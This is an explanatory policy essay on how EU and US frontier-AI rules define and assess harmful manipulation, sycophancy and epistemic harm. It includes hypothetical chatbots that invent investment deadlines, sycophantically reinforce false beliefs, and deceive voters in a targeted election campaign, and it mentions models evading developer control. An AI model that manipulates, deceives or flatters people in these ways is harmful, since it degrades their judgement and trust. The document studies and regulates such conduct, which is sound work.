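# Harmful manipulation and epistemic harm in frontier AI rules

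## What manipulation means and how frontier AI risk lists work

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them. Since 2023, developers and later governments have written rules that require developers to check these models for certain severe dangers. Each set of rules has a risk list, which names the harms a developer must assess. Most lists cover help with chemical or biological weapons and help with hacking, but only some include manipulation of people. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that developers must always assess, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The code defines it as strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. US state laws leave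 manipulation out and concentrate on events that kill many people or do great damage. Part of the disagreement arises because some people define manipulation more broadly than others.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Influence is the broadest term. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, mostly Google DeepMind researchers, divide it into coercion, exploitation and persuasion in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). Coercion, such as a threat of violence, leaves a person no real choice. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a person's beliefs or actions in a way they could, at least in theory, resist.

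Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Much manipulation involves no falsehood. For example, someone who uses a friend's guilt to get a loan may say nothing untrue.

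Suppose a man with $1,000 asks a chatbot where to invest it, and the chatbot recommends a fund of young technology companies. In one conversation, it tells him that the fund might gain $250 in a good year and lose $250 in a bad one, that many of the companies have yet to make a profit, and that the investment suits someone who can leave the money alone for five years. He can check all of this and take time to decide. In another conversation, the chatbot recommends the same fund but adds that only a few places remain and the offer closes at midnight, when the fund actually accepts new money every day.

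*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which restates the 2024 taxonomy to test models against it, calls this second tactic false urgency, which means pressing a person to decide by stressing a short deadline or making something seem scarce. The chatbot makes the same recommendation in both conversations, and it may even be good advice. The second conversation is also deceptive because the deadline is a lie. The chatbot could have manipulated him without saying anything false by playing on his fear of being poor in old age. If it had threatened to freeze his bank account until he invested, that would be coercion.

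The definitions are less settled than the example suggests. One common philosophical account, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, treats manipulation as intentional and covert. Their own definition for AI outputs drops both conditions. An output counts as manipulative if it is likely to convince people by the means above and likely to degrade their decision-making, whatever produced it. This definition suits AI because a machine's intentions are hard to inspect. Akbulut and colleagues write of "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason, which seems to make intention a condition again, although in practice they count tactics in transcripts. They also distinguish manipulation from nudging, which means changing how choices are laid out, for instance by setting a default option, but the 2024 paper had listed defaults and decoy options among the mechanisms of AI persuasion.

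Even with agreed definitions, real conversations mix the categories. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. On their account, a sound argument is also closer to manipulation in the guise of reason when the listener cannot follow its technical language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

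### Process harm and outcome harm

Process harm is the injury to a person's reasoning when a chatbot gets around their judgement instead of addressing it. Outcome harm is what happens to the person afterwards, such as a loss of savings or health. One often occurs without the other. If the man with $1,000 invests after the honest conversation and the fund loses money, he suffers outcome harm without process harm. If he invests because of the invented deadline and the fund gains 25%, the chatbot has still manipulated him, even though he is richer.

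Many philosophers regard manipulation as wrong in itself, usually because it undermines autonomy, though other considerations can outweigh the wrong. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, argue that people can correct a choice that departs from their own values only if they notice the departure. So they should be able to learn that someone is influencing them, how the technique works and what it does to their beliefs and decisions. In one of their cases, the ride-hailing company Uber showed drivers who were about to stop work how close they were to an arbitrary earnings target, such as "$6 away from making $40". Drivers could see the message but may not have noticed that it made going home feel like a loss, and people work harder to avoid losses than to make gains.

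A rule has to settle whether a duty requires process harm, outcome harm or both. Process harm is easier to check before release, because a developer can read transcripts and count manipulative techniques such as false deadlines. Outcomes take time, have many causes and vary from person to person. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an AI system that persuades users to count calories, which helps one reach a healthy weight but endangers another who is already underweight. They also expect process harm to lead to outcome harm, because people make worse choices when their judgement has been weakened. Researchers cannot ethically seriously harm participants to test a model, so Akbulut and colleagues use proxies. They measure propensity (how often a model uses manipulative techniques) for process harm, and efficacy (how far it changes people's beliefs or actions) for outcome harm. They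 found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

A process rule can cover too much. Advertising, charity appeals and public health campaigns all use guilt, fear and social pressure, and some of that does good. Requiring harm makes the rule narrower. The draft of the EU's AI Act that Bermúdez and colleagues examined banned subliminal techniques only if they materially distorted a person's behaviour and were reasonably likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Akbulut and colleagues read the final Act as also depending mainly on outcomes, because its ban requires actual or likely "significant harm". They think a test before release has to examine the process as well.

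The choice can be implicit in a definition. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the Akbulut study, describes harmful manipulation as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. An invented deadline followed by a good year for the fund qualifies under the study's own wording, but not under the announcement's.

### Epistemic harm without a manipulator

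Epistemic harm is damage to the ability of people or a whole society to form accurate beliefs and know whom to trust. Some writers use the term more narrowly. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) applies it to single chatbot responses and grades how badly each one breaks the norms of honest inquiry, from slightly softening the truth to clearly reinforcing a false belief. Manipulation is one cause of epistemic harm in the wider sense, but some other causes involve no intent to mislead.

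Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, is the best example. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a conversation between a sycophantic chatbot and a user who revises every belief exactly as probability theory requires. Even this user can spiral into great confidence in a false belief, partly because of the sycophancy. The effect persists when the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. It also persists when the chatbot cannot make up false claims, since true facts can mislead when someone picks only the ones that favour a hunch. The model therefore shows that these spirals require neither lies nor careless reasoning, but because the user is simulated, it does not measure how often real people spiral.

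Whether such a chatbot is manipulative depends on whether manipulation requires intention, which is disputed. Nothing in the set-up is intended to produce the false belief. But El-Sayed and colleagues, whose definition doesn't require intention, list sycophancy among the features that help a model persuade.

Other cases involve no persuasion. Bengio and colleagues describe automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over contrary evidence. In one experiment with 2,784 participants, people labelling data with AI help were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In another study, clinicians became about 6% worse at spotting tumours unaided within three months of getting AI support.

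The cause of harm is even harder to locate at the scale of a society. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems report news that other AI systems take in and spread, until the sources that people and machines rely on for basic facts become unreliable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues more generally that many AI deployments together may undermine shared knowledge even though no single one does. Such harm is hard to address with rules based on examining one model at a time.

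### How a threshold-based duty works

Most frontier AI rules examine models one at a time, and they tend to follow the same procedure. It is based on what Bengio and colleagues call an if-then commitment, which requires the developer to take stated precautions if a model reaches a stated level of ability, for example in hacking.

The procedure begins with a named harm severe enough to justify the analysis, such as an attack that shuts down a region's power grid. The developer then works out how a model could bring that harm about. In a cyberattack, the attacker picks a target, finds a weakness in its software, writes code to exploit it and keeps access long enough to do damage. At each stage, the developer asks what stops attackers today and whether the model would remove that obstacle. The analysis estimates uplift, meaning how much more harm someone could do with the model than without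 it. Uplift excludes the damage a novice could already do with a search engine and free hacking tools. Some developers also compare a new model with those already on the market. That baseline rises with every release, so a series of small increases can go unnoticed.

The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which extra safeguards or a halt are required. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The EU code uses systemic risk tiers, which developers must define at least partly by what the model can do. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then add safeguards and security controls. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then stop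 further development until the protections meet a higher standard.

Evaluators then test the model. They can't attack a real power grid to see whether a model is able to, so they use proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous activity. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, derives these tasks from the routes to harm, sets the test conditions and links each result to a specific claim about risk. Hacking is easy to score. For example, in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software.

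After testing a model, the developer must show that it is safe, and can do so in two ways. The easier is an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one, in which the developer argues that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries, and cites its failure to cross a series of capability limits as evidence. Once a model is strong enough to cross those limits, the developer has to argue that safeguards prevent the harm, for example because the model refuses harmful requests, monitors catch misuse and only vetted users get the riskiest functions. Test results can also be inconclusive. In 2025 several developers said they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

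A developer may set all this out as a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and in such industries the document stays in force from early design until the plant or machine goes out of service. Even with a safety case, someone must decide whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The process in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* ends with an assessment of that risk and this decision. Bengio and colleagues note that no established mechanism exists for validating such decisions before a model's release.

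Hacking fits this procedure fairly well. A model either breaks into the test network or fails to, the test hurts nobody, and few people dispute that a blackout is a harm. Safeguards are the hard part, because people who defend a network need much of the same help as people who attack it. With persuasion, the difficulty starts with the test, which measures a change of mind, perhaps a few points on a scale, in a person who may have had good reason for it. Google DeepMind's framework nevertheless lists harmful manipulation alongside weapons and hacking, and the EU code requires developers to assess it.

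## The case for listing manipulation: the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but gives little detail on how. The code of practice, drafted by independent experts whom the European Commission appointed, supplies that detail. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but CSET explains that the incentive is a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators treat a company that follows the code as complying with the Act. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance another way.

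The code deals with manipulation in its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, includes a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the chapter's obligations, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

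### What the definition covers

The chapter specifies four systemic risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale cyberattacks. For any other risk, a signatory first decides whether it is systemic, for instance by considering whether it is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could spread at scale. Signatories don't take this step for the four specified risks, so they can't decline to assess manipulation on the ground that it isn't systemic.

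The manipulation entry covers risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The word "enabling" means the entry covers misuse by people, such as a propagandist who uses a model to write to voters. The chapter also lists a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive as a source of risk.

The chapter's glossary doesn't define "strategic", which ordinarily implies a plan to move people towards some goal. On that reading, the entry would cover a company that tuned its chatbot to flatter users into supporting a political party, but not a sycophantic chatbot that confirms a user's false hunch, because nobody planned the false belief.

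The definition relies almost entirely on the word "distortion" to separate manipulation from legitimate influence, because it lists persuasion among the means, alongside deception and personalised targeting. Persuasion can be entirely rational, as El-Sayed and colleagues' taxonomy recognises. If a health ministry uses a model to explain the evidence for a vaccine to ten million people, it is strategically persuading a large population. The only reason to exclude this case is that an accurate explanation distorts nothing, but the chapter offers no test for deciding when an explanation is no longer accurate enough.

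The target must be either a large population or high-stakes decision-makers. The text does not specify how large the population must be or list which offices qualify. The saver with $1,000 who is told about an invented deadline is outside the definition unless a great many other savers are told the same thing. A few finance ministers or military commanders could be enough, since their decisions affect millions of people.

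A second sentence adds that the risk includes much stronger capabilities for persuasion, deception and targeting, particularly in multi-turn interactions (conversations of several exchanges), where a model can learn what moves a person and adapt to it, which a leaflet cannot do. The sentence also singles out cases where people "are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect such influence". This is close to the philosophical view that manipulation is covert, although someone may know they are talking to a machine and still miss how it is working on them. Neither feature is required, because under the glossary whatever follows the word "including" is a minimum and not a complete list. Model-written leaflets can therefore count, but a developer that tested only leaflets would probably not have done enough.

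The entry ends by describing possible damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, including exploitation based on protected characteristics such as religion or disability. The duty applies even if the developer has not found a victim. Severity still matters because, under a recital (an introductory clause that guides interpretation), signatories resolve doubts about the list by considering how probable and severe the harm is.

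### From scenario to report

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can hold thousands of conversations with voters at once. The chapter requires the developer to begin with scenarios of how the risk might occur. In one, a foreign government might use the model to run fake local accounts in the month before a referendum, with the model adapting its arguments to what each voter reveals.

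The developer then gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as studies of past influence campaigns, incident records or interviews with people who might be vulnerable. It also evaluates the model, using methods at least as good as the state of the art. The chapter's examples include adversarial testing, simulations and studies of human uplift. Testers must be able to get as much out of the model as a relevant attacker could. In the referendum scenario, they would give it the voter data and software that a well-funded campaign might have. The evaluation team must also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because testers learn little about how well a model could impersonate a voter if it refuses to try.

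The developer uses this evidence to model how harm could occur and to estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a judgement in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for severity. Allowing judgements in words is sensible for manipulation, because nobody can put a reliable figure on the damage from a distorted referendum.

The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing its findings with criteria it set beforehand and adding a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after testing, that the tests missed some of its ability, and that the safeguards fail. If the risk is too high, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. To counter the fake accounts, for instance, it might limit automated access to customers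 whose identity it has checked.

Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier reference model. The reference model can be one released before July 2025, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds for thinking its risk unacceptable. The second applies if the developer searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. The developer must then treat the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty. The second exception could matter more for manipulation than for hacking, which has more independent testers.

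Finally, by the time of release, the developer must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. In the report, the developer must justify its decision to proceed and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials could read some of the test conversations with voters. Developers normally update the reports for their most capable models every six months.

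The public gets much less information, because a signatory publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Someone could therefore vote in the referendum without learning what the developer had found. CSET criticises the publication rule as a serious limit on outside scrutiny.

### Why listing manipulation commits developers to a threshold

Listing manipulation has its largest practical effect in Measure 4.1 of the chapter, which sets the criteria for an acceptable risk. For each specified risk, a signatory must define measurable systemic risk tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier above any the model has reached. A signatory may also use other measures to define the tiers, such as how often the model manipulates people unprompted.

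For risks other than the four specified ones, a developer may use other appropriate criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, a company might identify a risk to public mental health from people's dependence on companion chatbots. It could argue that no measure of the model's ability captures this danger, and base its decision on a criterion such as the share of long-term users who report distress. The company can't make the same argument about manipulation, because Measure 4.1 doesn't allow this exception for any of the four specified risks.

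Listing manipulation therefore commits each signatory to defining in advance a tier of manipulative ability that its model has not reached, and to describing the safeguards it would need there. The signatory must also estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Without the listing, signatories would still have had to consider threats to democratic processes, which the code includes among its examples to help them identify risks themselves. But they could have concluded that the risk was not systemic, or assessed it without tiers.

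The developer still chooses the measure and decides how much risk to accept, but must justify both. In CSET's view, setting the tiers beforehand prevents a company from relaxing its standards as a release date approaches. This seems right, but it does less to prevent a company from choosing lenient tiers at the start. Two signatories could follow the procedure and still set very different tiers for the same ability, and the frameworks that developers have published do differ.

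Capability is also an incomplete guide to this risk. A moderately persuasive model with 500 million users may distort more beliefs than a highly persuasive one with 5,000. The chapter states that some systemic risks grow with a model's reach, and it lists the number of users as a possible source of risk. Yet it requires tiers to be based on capability and makes reach an optional addition. Whether anyone can measure manipulative ability well enough to set such tiers is also disputed.

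### What changed during the drafting

The code's demands on developers changed over nine months of drafting. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came with a warning that even unchanged passages were not final, because the drafters might not have reached them yet. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, contained 16 commitments that applied only to models with systemic risk, compared with ten in the final version.

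The third draft also left out key performance indicators, which are standard measures of how well a company meets a commitment, and sharpened the reporting duties instead. The drafters told stakeholders not to expect such indicators in the final version. The code would therefore have no common measure for manipulation. Each company reports against its own measure, and the AI Office has to work out whether those measures are comparable.

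The drafts also provoked an argument about how far a code may reinterpret the law. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed in March to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, pointed out that under the Act a model can pose systemic risk because of its capabilities or its size and reach. It also cited case law that reserves essential rules to the legislature. Reach matters for manipulation, as the example of the 500 million users shows. The final text treats a link to advanced capabilities as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk, but growth with reach only as a contributing one.

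The final list of four risks is much narrower than everyday worries about AI and public debate. The chapter lists false content, radicalising content, freedom of information and concentration of power only as examples that signatories draw on when they look for further risks. Large amounts of careless machine-written news could misinform millions of people. If nobody is trying to steer them, this doesn't fit the definition of harmful manipulation, and it gets a full assessment only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk.

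### The reasons for including it

Supporters can start from the Act itself. Its systemic risks include harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Recital 110, which the chapter cites as a basis for its list, mentions negative effects on democratic processes and the facilitation of disinformation. A list that covered only weapons, hacking and loss of control would address the first three kinds of harm well, but would address harm to fundamental rights and society as a whole mostly incidentally. The code's drafters were in a stronger position than if they had needed to make the case from scratch, because the law they were implementing already covered such harms.

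Democratic processes are the clearest example. There may be no way to repair the harm if a hidden campaign changes the result of a close referendum, whereas a power grid shut down by hackers fails visibly and engineers can restore it. By the time anyone finds the campaign, the government may already have acted on the result, and people voting a second time would no longer trust the first vote. The chapter lists irreversibility as one sign of a systemic risk. Another is that a small number of actors can cause disproportionate harm, which would apply to a small team running thousands of conversations at once.

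The fundamental rights argument for listing manipulation applies even when the manipulation doesn't change the outcome. If a model detects that someone is religious and uses that to frighten them away from voting, that person has been wronged even if the same candidate would have won. This is process harm, and a rule that applied only after physical injury or financial loss would miss it.

Supporters also appeal to precaution. The chapter's seventh recital gives the precautionary principle an important role where missing or poor data prevent a complete assessment, and it directs signatories to take account of current trends in research and adoption. Manipulation fits this description because researchers may need years to establish how persuasive models affect an electorate, while developers release new models every few months. Assessing the risk takes a company some staff time and experiments,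 whereas a mistake could affect an entire country.

Precaution supports looking for manipulation risk, but it doesn't determine where to set a risk tier. Nor does it explain why manipulation is one of the four listed risks, since many other dangers also have incomplete data, including several that the chapter leaves to developers' judgement. To justify the listing, supporters also have to argue that the risk could grow with model capability and spread quickly, a claim that can be tested.

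Another, more practical reason to list manipulation is that developers hold evidence nobody else has, such as unreleased models, versions without safeguards and records of use. They do not always look for danger on their own initiative. CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. If companies neglect voluntary tests for those dangers, few are likely to volunteer to test for manipulation, which is more awkward to study and closer to what makes a chatbot popular.

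### The separate ban in Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act also prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion provision covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

The ban and the code apply at different points. Article 5 concerns a system that someone sells or uses, such as a debt-advice app that frightens elderly customers into taking ruinous loans. The code concerns the underlying general-purpose model before release, when its developer may not know that such an app will exist. The code requires assessment and does not outlaw any particular conversation. Its definition requires a large population or powerful targets, but not significant harm to a person. The debt app could therefore break the ban with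 a few hundred customers, without approaching the scale that the code describes. The referendum campaign could fit the code's definition even if it were impossible to show that any one voter suffered significant harm.

The main criticism of the ban is that its harm condition makes it too narrow. The injury to judgement that worried Bermúdez and colleagues can occur well before anyone can prove it led to serious damage. The condition helps keep ordinary advertising out of the ban, but it leaves a gap where many people each suffer a small distortion of judgement. The code's duty to assess models covers part of that gap.

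The European Commission has so far seen no need to widen the ban. Its first annual review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), drew on consultations with member states and 547 responses from companies, civil society and others. Just over 10% of respondents wanted further prohibitions. One suggestion was to ban the use of AI-generated personas in political messaging, which the Commission listed among the practices that did not appear to meet the threshold for prohibition. It also concluded that Article 5 already covers the worst cases of manipulative interface design and addictive features, and that consumer law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may cover others. It reached a similar conclusion on companion and mental-health chatbots, but promised to monitor both areas closely.

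Most member states also saw no need for a change, mainly because they had no evidence to judge by. The bans had applied since 2 February 2025, but the enforcement rules were not due to apply until 2 August 2026, and countries were still naming the responsible authorities. The review therefore provides little evidence of how well the manipulation ban works. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), lawmakers have since added a separate ban through a package of amendments. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content, and applies from 2 December 2026.

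### Signatories and enforcement in late 2026

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it too has promised to assess harmful manipulation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

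Meta refused to sign the code. Euronews (2025) reported the company's complaint that the code restricts innovation and that Europe is on "the wrong path on AI". According to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the code creates legal uncertainty and contains measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". These objections are to the code as a whole, not specifically to its entry on manipulation. Meta must still comply with the Act, which requires it to assess systemic risk if it has a model that carries such risk. But it has not accepted the code's definition of harmful manipulation or the requirement to set tiers for it.

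For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these obligations. According to *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum fine for the largest companies is billions of euros.

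The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and asked companies whose models pose systemic risk additional questions about their duties under the Act. Nothing published so far shows the Office taking action against a developer over harmful manipulation. The Commission has investigated Grok, but under the Digital Services Act and over sexual images.

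Staffing may limit how closely the Office can check a developer's work on manipulation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. The chapter's chairs had called for 100 in the Office's AI safety unit. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The same unit also has to cover weapons, hacking and loss of control, where it can rely more on established testing methods.

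The Office has sought outside help. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described plans for a €9.08 million tender in six lots, including one on harmful manipulation. Contractors would hold workshops on how the risk could arise and build tests for the Office. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial intelligence act*, also asks for "corresponding thresholds". If that work succeeds, officials would have their own benchmark for judging the tiers that companies choose.

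Detailed guidance has been slower to appear. In March 2026 the signatories' taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, discussed how to define realistic manipulation scenarios involving chatbots, apps and widely distributed AI-generated content. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reported that the methods needed further work. In July the taskforce considered how information about real-world use could supplement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. In October the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave a detailed interpretation, with a checklist, of the commitment on who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. There appears to be no equivalent for harmful manipulation, so developers still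 decide for themselves what counts as a large population and how much manipulative ability is too much.

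## The case for limiting the list to catastrophic harm: US state laws

California, New York and Illinois also require large AI developers to assess severe risks from their models, but none of their laws lists manipulation among those risks. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. New York amended its RAISE Act along similar lines. Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

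The procedure in SB 53 resembles the EU code's. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, tests its models and applies safeguards. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, whereas a signatory of the EU code publishes one only where necessary. Californians may therefore learn more than Europeans about a company's tests for weapons or hacking, but the law gives them no way to find out whether the company tested for manipulation.

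### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by its cause. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

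- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Some harms don't count even if they meet these conditions. A developer can disregard information that a model outputs if people can find it elsewhere in substantially the same form. It can also disregard lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving both the model and other software if the model didn't materially contribute to that harm.

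The other two states use nearly the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Illinois differs mainly in enforcement, by requiring independent audits of developers.

A company can still include manipulation in its published framework, as Google DeepMind has done. It is unclear whether California could hold the company to that promise. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, but it defines a framework as a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks, which do not include manipulation.

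### Earlier and pending bills

The short list is older than SB 53. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding California bill also by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to the digest on Legiplex, a legislative database, the bill would have made developers responsible for preventing "critical harm" and required them to hire outside auditors. Its definition covered mass casualties from weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure or from certain crimes by a model with limited human oversight. A fourth category covered other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. A regulator might have tried to fit a large manipulation campaign into that category, which SB 53 lacks.

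Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have also proposed frontier AI bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all current US bills define catastrophic risk as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. It contrasts them with the EU's rules, which also cover societal risks such as large-scale manipulation.

The main federal proposals follow the state laws. In mid-2026 a bipartisan group of House members released a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, it uses the same figures as SB 53 and lists the causes of harm as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also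 finds that the draft's definitions largely match those in the state laws. The draft would stop states from legislating on how developers build AI systems, so states might later be unable to require developers to test for manipulation. In July one of the draft's sponsors, Representative Jay Obernolte, prepared a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), that also regulates developers by reference to catastrophic risk.

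Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been working on their own bill. Semafor quotes Cruz describing its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which would be narrower than SB 53. Roll Call reports that President Trump signed an executive order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, with a focus on cybersecurity. The White House has not imposed a list of risks.

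Anthropic has also promoted the narrow definition, although it signed the EU code and so agreed to assess manipulation in Europe. Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) recommends a federal definition in line with SB 53's. Its four categories are biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI-accelerated AI development, according to Quartz (2026). In October the company circulated a draft bill in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Manipulation is not among the three causes that would permit a block, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

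| Law or proposal | Covered causes | Casualties or damage | Manipulation listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Weapons; cyberattack or certain crimes without human oversight; evading control | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | No, apart from some theft by deception |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | No |
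| SB 315, Illinois | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | No |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Weapons; attacks on critical infrastructure; certain crimes with limited oversight; comparable grave harms | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, at least $500 million in damage | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Weapons; cyberattack; harmful autonomous action | As SB 53 | No |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Biological weapon; cyberattack; evading control | As SB 53, but the risk must be imminent | No |

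### An election campaign under SB 53

Suppose a political consultant uses a frontier model to hold private conversations with two million Californians in the month before an election for governor. The model infers what each voter cares about and generates a false reason not to vote for one candidate. For a nurse, the reason is that the candidate secretly plans to close her hospital, and for a farmer, it is that the candidate will cut off his water. As a result, 60,000 of the candidate's supporters stay home, and the candidate loses by 20,000 votes.

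The campaign easily fits the EU code's definition of harmful manipulation. Under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, the developer could probably foresee such a campaign, and the model contributed materially to it, since no consultant could personally hold two million conversations. But the campaign doesn't clearly meet any other part of SB 53's definition.

Nobody has died or suffered a serious injury, so to qualify, the campaign would have to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The Act counts intangible property, such as a patent, but a vote or a fair election is not ordinarily property. The new governor's policies might eventually cost businesses billions, but it would be very hard to attribute those losses to the incident rather than to later decisions by the governor and the legislature.

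The single-incident requirement is more open to argument because the Act does not define "incident". A court might accept a prosecutor's argument that the campaign was one incident, since one person planned it for one purpose, or the developer's reply that it consisted of two million separate conversations over a month.

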